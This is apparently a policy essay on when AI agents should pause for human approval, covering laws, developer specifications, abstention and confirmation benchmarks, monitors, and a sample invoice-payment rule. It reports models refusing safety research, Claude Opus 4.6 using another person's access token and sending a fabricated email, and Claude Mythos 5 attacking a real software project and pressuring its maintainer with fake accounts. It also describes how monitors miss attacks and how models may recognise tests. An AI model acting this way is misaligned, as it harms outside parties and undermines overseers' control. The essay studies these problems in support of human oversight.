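A model defers when it pauses for permission, because a person then decides. Admitting ignorance may be only an abstention, since the user may have nobody else to ask. A refusal on policy grounds shows little about whether the model knows its limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do the research. A test that counted every refusal as caution would have credited those two models for turning down useful work.

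### The law on frontier models

The main laws on frontier models regulate what developers do before and after releasing a model. None of them specifies when a model must hand over to a human during use, who must take over, or how to test whether the model hands over the right cases.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Those companies must design any handover themselves. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

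Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its chairs drafted the safety part assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, uses the phrase "trigger points" for moments when the developer runs extra evaluations, for example after using a certain amount of computing power for training, not for moments when the model must hand over to a human. The code also lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: weapons such as biological ones,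 loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. A model that invents legal citations would probably matter under the code only if this contributed to a systemic risk.

The code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to behave. It must cover the model's principles, how the model prioritises instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). The specification doesn't have to list the situations in which the model should ask a person, although UNECE requires almost the same list from makers of lane-keeping cars.

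The omission follows from the chapter's scope, which covers models and not the finished systems that companies build from them. One model may serve a nurse, a programmer and a script that runs unattended overnight, so its developer can't say who should receive a handover in all three cases. The company that builds the finished system can, but the Act's human oversight rules apply only to systems that count as high-risk.

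The two American laws have a similar gap. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition of the harm thus includes the absence of oversight, but the law doesn't require a model to seek oversight before it acts.

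California comes closest to specifying a boundary by requiring transparency reports to state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. For a general-purpose model, the intended uses could be as broad as "writing, coding and research". A description that broad would give the model few specific limits to check, unlike the operating conditions defined for an automated car.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while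 California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Neither difference adds a duty to hand over to a human. However, New York's law lets a new state office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its requirements could become more specific.

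### What developers promise

Developers' own documents describe handovers in more detail than the laws do. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. Under this document, Claude should admit what it doesn't know and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model discusses, but Claude should still, by default, tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services if someone's life is at risk. These defaults are useful even though they don't identify who should take over, because a user who gets an evasive answer may not realise they need to find help elsewhere.

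Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person slows long tasks considerably. Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it continues with other work, and to keep its choices reversible. It should be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

Chow's rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a pause takes ten minutes. If deleting the wrong database would destroy 200 hours of work, or 12,000 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10/12,000, or about 0.08%. If renaming the wrong file would take five minutes to fix, asking is never worthwhile, even if the agent is certain to get it wrong. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level would therefore ask too often about file names and not often enough about databases.

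Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, although Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it considers wrong. Accepting oversight should generally take priority over Claude's other values when they conflict. This supports people's power to intervene but does not require Claude to hand over to them.

OpenAI's equivalent, the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking assigns no numerical values to these outcomes, so it doesn't set a confidence threshold for answering. A model that answers whenever it is at least 30% confident and one that waits until it is 95% confident could both be consistent with it.

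For agents, OpenAI's main idea is an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers the subgoals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop for clarification or approval. Defining handover triggers in this scope is promising because the person who sets the task usually knows which steps matter most, but it depends on that person anticipating the dangerous step.

Neither company sets a maximum time for a reply or a pass mark for how often the model must ask. Both can revise these documents at any time. The documents are best read as design goals, and only measurements can show how well the models meet them.

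### Accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

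Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting four right. The guesser ranks higher, with a score of 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first model gave none. With a penalty of 3 points for each mistake, which suits a 75% confidence target, the guesser would score 64 − 108 = −44. Developers competing on the usual scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

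The effect shows up in results from GPT-5's system card, the report on safety and performance that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. OpenAI compared an older model with a newer one of similar size:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
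| Coverage | 99% | 48% |
| Selective risk | 76% | 54% |
| Average loss if an error costs 20 and an abstention costs 1 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The older model answers slightly more questions correctly, but it makes almost three times as many mistakes. At the ratio of losses in the last row, the newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, still answered far too often, since abstaining on every question would have a loss of only 1. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and a model that can search the web would do much better, so these figures shouldn't be taken as error rates in ordinary use.

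OpenAI also tested whether models would answer when an essential input was missing, by removing the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Like testing whether a retinal scanner rejects a blank photograph, this method has the advantage that the tester knows for certain the system should not answer.

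Researchers at Meta published AbstentionBench in 2025 to test whether language models abstain when a question has no proper answer. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 of this kind. Some have a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a question might give a train's departure and arrival times but not the distance, and ask for its speed. The researchers tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each reply abstained.

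They found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests that this is probably because such training usually rewards a correct final answer, so a model may learn to always give an answer. Careful instructions in the system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

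These models are now old, so AbstentionBench's results may not hold for current ones. Results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, suggest that developers can improve this behaviour quickly. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 factual questions and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered a little over half correctly. It answered 88% of the remaining questions wrongly and abstained on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, had similar accuracy but answered only about 50% of the remaining questions wrongly. That is roughly 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from 41.

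A model can abstain and answer in the same reply, as Qwen 3.5 often did, so a useful score needs to separate at least four outcomes: right, wrong, abstained, and abstained but also answered. The test also needs to include answerable questions, to detect models that defer too often.

### Whether agents ask before acting

An agent that knows every relevant fact may still need permission to act. Developers have started to report in system cards whether agents ask for it, but they usually test their own products and use their own lists of risky actions.

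OpenAI's system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, reports that the model made 13 mistakes in an early test of 100 tasks without safeguards. Five were hard to reverse or potentially serious, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before consequential steps and tested it on 607 tasks, covering actions such as payments, emails and deleting calendar events. The model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

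An agent that asks before 92% of consequential actions has only a 66% chance (0.92^5) of asking every time in a task with five such actions, if the failures are independent. The 92% figure also counts only failures to ask, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This resembles a lane-keeping car's check that its driver is available, but the fallback is much easier because a web browser can stop where it is. In both cases, activity doesn't prove that the person is paying attention.

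Models also vary in how well they recognise that they need more information. Ambig-SWE tested this in software agents by removing details from real bug reports and giving the full versions to a simulated user whom the agent could question. Agents that asked performed up to 74% better than those that worked from the incomplete report alone. The models could use the answers they got, but when left to decide whether to ask, they often failed to tell a complete report from an incomplete one.

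More capable agents may act without permission more often. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model as sometimes too willing to take risky actions without asking. In one case, it needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub and used an access token it had found, although it knew the token belonged to someone else. In tests using a graphical interface, when a user asked it to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. Neither mistake came from uncertainty about how to do the task, so a confidence threshold wouldn't necessarily have stopped either.

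The opposite design, which asks before nearly every action, runs into the problems with human attention described earlier. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but a person who has just approved 50 in a row may not read the 51st. In a separate Anthropic study of agent use, new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is closer to supervising a level 2 car than to receiving a handover.

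In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a middle course, in which a separate classifier blocks actions that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. For an agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day, that is about four blocks, few enough for a person to review properly. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Reporting both error rates is more informative than Operator's single figure because it lets readers judge the trade-off.

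### An attack on a real software project

During a cybersecurity safety test in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

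AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, as quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models therefore took such actions in one of their 79 runs.

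UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off. It notes that the public doesn't get these models under this combination of conditions. The 21% is therefore better evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves when little besides its own judgement restrains it, and isn't an estimate of how often it would attack someone in ordinary use.

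Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that judgement in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise in simulations. They compared what the model did during the task with its answers when asked directly about the task's scope. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. According to UK AISI, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise didn't lower the rate of attacks.

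This is a serious problem for any test that relies on questions. A developer could ask a model whether it should tamper with a stranger's software and get the right answer every time, but still learn little about what the model would do halfway through a long task. A permission test has to give the agent a chance to act and record whether it does.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this were invalid. Even a sincere belief wouldn't have justified attacking. Suppose the model was 95% sure that the maintainer was simulated, and that attacking a real person would be 1,000 times as bad as pausing to check. The expected loss from attacking would be 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, compared with 1 for pausing. The model would have needed to be more than 99.9% sure. If nobody is available to answer, as may happen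 in an automated test, a sensible fallback is to leave the project alone and continue with the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a simulation. Otherwise, such a mention could excuse almost anything a model did in a test. UK AISI reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also included more frequent statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

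AISI learned of the attack from a security monitor, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped all related tests. Like the monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary, this one did not need the model to signal uncertainty. But it raised the alarm only after the agent had acted against someone outside the test.

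The American reporting rules probably wouldn't cover this incident, even if it happened in California. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, but Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer. Under the EU code, the attempt would more likely count as a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A near miss may be a reason for a developer to update its risk report, but the code's reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days apply only to serious incidents.

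## Which lessons carry over to frontier model oversight

Handover rules about specific actions, such as payments or deletions, carry over fairly well to general-purpose models. Rules that depend on a known setting have to be rewritten for each deployment. A carmaker knows that its car will be on a road with a driver behind the wheel, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what the model will be doing or who could take over from it.

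### A boundary for each deployment

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that other industries don't try. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle. A model therefore needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering the application, the assets at stake, the groups who could suffer discrimination, and the exact job of any human in the loop.

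*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) puts a boundary of this kind into a form that software can partly check. Its "operational envelope" lists an agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the rules it must never break, the relevant regulations and its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag transactions, file reports and escalate, but it may not approve loans or trade, and it must never tell a customer that the firm has reported them.

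Some of these conditions are much easier to enforce than others. Approving a loan is a distinct command, so the firm can deny the agent access to it. Whether an email hints at a report depends on the email's meaning, and a check on meaning can fail. For the same reason, an agent's actions are easier to limit than a chatbot's advice. This advantage shrinks for agents that operate a web browser. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that these agents can do whatever a person could do with a computer and browser.

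A tight boundary also makes an agent less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends one for straightforward work such as processing claims, but acknowledges that it makes the agent far less general-purpose. An assistant that answers email, books travel and edits spreadsheets has a domain almost as wide as office work.

Even a good boundary covers only the conditions its writers anticipated. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that written domains rest on people's understanding of how conditions vary. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent, while screening customers as assigned, missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

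The main objection to setting boundaries for each deployment is that this leaves the model itself unregulated. If 1,000 companies build on a model that tends to act without permission, each has to discover the problem separately, and few can fix it. A developer's use of its own model may not be assessed at all. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

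This objection seems right, and it is a reason to add duties for developers, but the boundaries would still be useful. Aviation regulators certify both aircraft and, separately, the engines they use. Regulators could similarly require a model developer to publish how often its model requests human approval before each of a standard set of irreversible actions.

### Confidence, lists and monitors

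An agent can hand over to a human because its own confidence is low, because the action is on a list of actions that always need approval, or because separate software flags the action.

Confidence looks like the weakest trigger. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases and asked whether to act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, meaning they tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. A company that switched to a cheaper model from the same family could therefore get far more handovers without changing its instructions.

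The researchers corrected much of this. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Training a small Qwen model on worked examples raised its share to 100%, but that fell to about 84% when the researchers stopped supplying the accuracy figure. The trained model could apply Chow's rule but still had to be given a reliable probability. These models are small or old, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better.

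A fixed list of handover conditions doesn't require a probability estimate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. On a subset of these, every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out the task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But the three models that received explicit written rules followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy.

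A developer can also use a list to settle cases where people disagree. The three annotators in Pochampally's study gave the same answer in only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so a developer can't just tell an agent to use common sense. Software outside the model can also enforce the list.

Lists are weak because the danger of an action often depends on context. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one could leak secrets. An outside monitor can account for such differences. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the monitor in Anthropic's programming agent. The company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them.

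The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic benefits from selling agents that need fewer interruptions. Still, the gap is very large. In the published counts, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that the monitor is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still misses 11% of cases. The monitor is also a machine-learning classifier, so engineers can't verify it as thoroughly as the simple monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

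It would make sense to require a handover for a list of actions known to be dangerous, and to use a monitor to decide when other actions need one. The model's own uncertainty could trigger additional handovers but could never cancel one that the list or monitor requires.

### Getting a useful answer from a person

For an agent that can wait, the wording of the request matters much more than a ten-second warning. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear. In one of its examples, a Tencent coding tool explains a database command in plain language, including that it won't change the original data. A request should also ask only one thing. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions but was much less reliable for mixed ones. For example, answering "yes" to "May I pay this, and from which account?" doesn't identify the account.

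Asking for approval earlier, at the planning stage, may also help. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of its requests to take individual steps. Plans may need changing more often, but people may also read them more carefully.

The receiver's attention declines quickly. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A rule about receivers therefore needs to limit the number of requests as well as require expertise. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A low rate of overruling could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer isn't reading. An employer could tell which by occasionally planting a request that the reviewer should reject.

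*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a stronger AI model take over when a weaker one is likely to fail. This could reduce the number of requests that reach people, but it isn't a handover to a human, and the two models may have the same blind spots.

### When an agent can safely pause

Pausing an agent is often safer than stopping a car, because an unsent email can wait, while a car stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous within seconds. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no supervisor is reachable or no approval policy covers it, which is a good fallback for most office work.

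Stopping to wait for a human is a bad fallback if the harm grows during the wait or if stopping leaves a job half done. An agent moving a hospital's appointments to a new system could stop with half of the patients in each system. An agent blocking a cyberattack could let the attack continue if it stopped. The operator needs to decide beforehand how to restore the old system in the first case, and which protective steps the agent may take alone in the second. The agent could also check that someone is available to take over before it starts something it can't safely interrupt, as a lane-keeping car checks for an available driver.

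Improvised fallbacks can be worse than stopping. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. As in the Cruise crash, the danger came from trying to recover from a problem.

### Tests that a model might recognise

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines both kinds of deferral error in a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, recall is the share of the missing facts that its questions address, and

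Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has ten missing facts. One agent asks 50 questions and covers all ten, so its precision is 20%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score is 33%. Another asks four relevant questions and covers four facts, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 40% and its F1 score is 57%. The second agent scores higher even though it guesses six of the facts. Guessing may be acceptable for a holiday booking but not for a drug order, so it would be safer to set separate caps on unnecessary questions and missed facts, as for medical chatbots.

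Agreement with human judgement can mislead as well. Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on risky words, and it matched the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But across 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule gave different decisions in only nine. Pairs like these would be useful in an official test. Wording matters too, since one model's rate of choosing to act changed by 52.5 percentage points between equivalent versions of the same question.

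Outside testers can keep some of the test secret, much as approval authorities choose the parameters of a car's track tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's monitor and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned and published this work voluntarily, whereas carmakers must have their cars tested.

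A language model might behave better because it recognises a test, which a car can do only if somebody programs it to. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. Such awareness is a serious problem for tests of a model's judgement, but it matters less for controls outside the model. If payment software rejects every transfer above £5,000, for example, the limit works whether or not the model recognises a test.

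Records from real use can also help. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the monitor may not explain the whole difference. But an agent's log can record every action, including those for which it should have asked a human and didn't. A regulator could require companies to have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the recorded actions.

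### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a month and authorises an agent to pay them. A complete handover rule might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The agent may pay approved suppliers in pounds, against a matching purchase order, up to a daily total of £50,000. The payment software enforces these limits. |
| Trigger | The agent must ask about any invoice above £5,000, a new supplier, changed bank details, a possible duplicate, or a mismatch with the order. A monitor can flag other payments. |
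| Notice | The request names the supplier, the amount and the reason for stopping. It arrives at least two working days before payment is due, if the invoice came in time. |
| Receiver | A trained clerk who can check the supplier's details independently, with no more than 30 requests a day and a named deputy. |
| Fallback | The agent holds that payment and continues with the others. After four hours the request goes to the deputy, and then to the finance manager. Silence never counts as approval. |
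| Test | An outside tester plants 300 invoices that need a handover among 1,000 that don't, leaves some requests unanswered, and repeats the test whenever the model changes. |

The £5,000 limit can come from Chow's rule. Suppose that a check takes £4 of staff time, that 0.1% of the invoices that pass the automatic checks are still wrong, that the company never recovers the money, and that the clerk catches 80% of errors. Checking is worthwhile for amounts above

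£4 / (0.001 × 0.8) = £5,000.

If the clerk caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit would rise to about £29,400, because each check would prevent so little loss. If 5% of requests involving changed bank details were fraudulent and the clerk caught 80% of the fraud, checking would be worthwhile above £100, so it is simplest to check all of those requests.

Waiting costs little here, since paying a £10,000 invoice a day late adds about £3.30 at 12% annual interest. Wages would need a different fallback, as would an electricity bill that a clinic must pay today to keep its power. The company could require a person to approve those payments in advance.

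If the agent stopped all 300 planted invoices, its true miss rate on similar invoices would probably be below 1%. The test should use the finished system with a dummy bank account, so that the agent really has to act.

### Who should write the rules

The best argument for sector-style rules is that they can be specific. A financial regulator knows how payment fraud works and can set limits in pounds. UNECE could settle on ten seconds because it was regulating one type of machine on one type of road. But one assistant might help with a tax return, a prescription and a car insurance claim, which fall in different sectors, and sector rules can take years to write.

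Regulating only deployed products would put the duty on the company that chooses the notice, the receiver and the fallback. That company often has a strong incentive to get them right. In Tuan and Sanyal's example, Vietnamese law holds the bank, not the software vendor, liable for a missed sanctions match. Product rules would also spare developers from predicting every use. But they don't work well for flaws that only the developer can fix, and they may not cover developers' in-house use of their own models.

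Developers can act much faster than either kind of regulator. Anthropic tested its monitor over several months and then changed the default for its individual and team subscribers within days. Developers can also train a model to follow approval lists, which most of their customers can't do. But they choose which tests to run and publish, and they compete partly on how rarely their agents interrupt people. Khlaaf makes a more basic objection, that a system can do what its developer intended and still cause harm. For example, an agent that promptly pays a convincing fraudster might satisfy its specification.

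Product rules seem the best starting point because they can cover all six parts. Sector regulators could then add approval lists and numerical limits for the most dangerous uses. Developers would still need duties of their own, at least to publish standard measurements of how their models hand over to humans and to apply handover rules to their internal agents.

### Calls for human control in 2026

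On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The guardrails are political aims and don't yet include a trigger, a receiver or a test.

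| Proposed guardrail | What it would need to become testable |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | A list of actions that need approval, a maximum miss rate, a time limit for stepping in, and a fallback if nobody does |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A definition that includes missed handovers that caused no damage, and a deadline in hours or days |
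| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A right of access to models and logs, tests that the experts choose, and a consequence for failing |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Narrower goals, such as a maximum rate of help with specified dangerous requests |

The word "always" is the part of the principle that most needs defining. The driver of a level 3 car isn't controlling it while watching a film, and a driverless taxi has no driver. The principle would prohibit both if control means that a person makes each decision, but it would allow almost anything if control only means that somebody could in theory switch the system off. A testable version would specify, for each use, which decisions a person must make and how quickly that person must be able to stop the system.

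The government's own advisers doubt that a broader promise is achievable at present. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). An international standard that required consistently correct behaviour would therefore be impossible to verify, but regulators could now test one that required approval before specified actions, enforced by software.

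Leaders of AI companies have also called for third-party oversight, according to *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. To test whether they have accepted such oversight, a government would need to know who the third party is, what it may inspect and which results would stop a release.

Burnham's main worry was that AI could soon improve itself with little human involvement. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its September use of research agents at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A handover rule could apply here too, by requiring an agent to get approval before it starts a large training run, changes how a new model is rewarded or alters the systems that monitor it. The request would go to a researcher with enough time to understand it, and if nobody answered, the run wouldn't start. That pause would be physically safe, but the company could lose its lead over a competitor, so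 an outside auditor would need to check the logs. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
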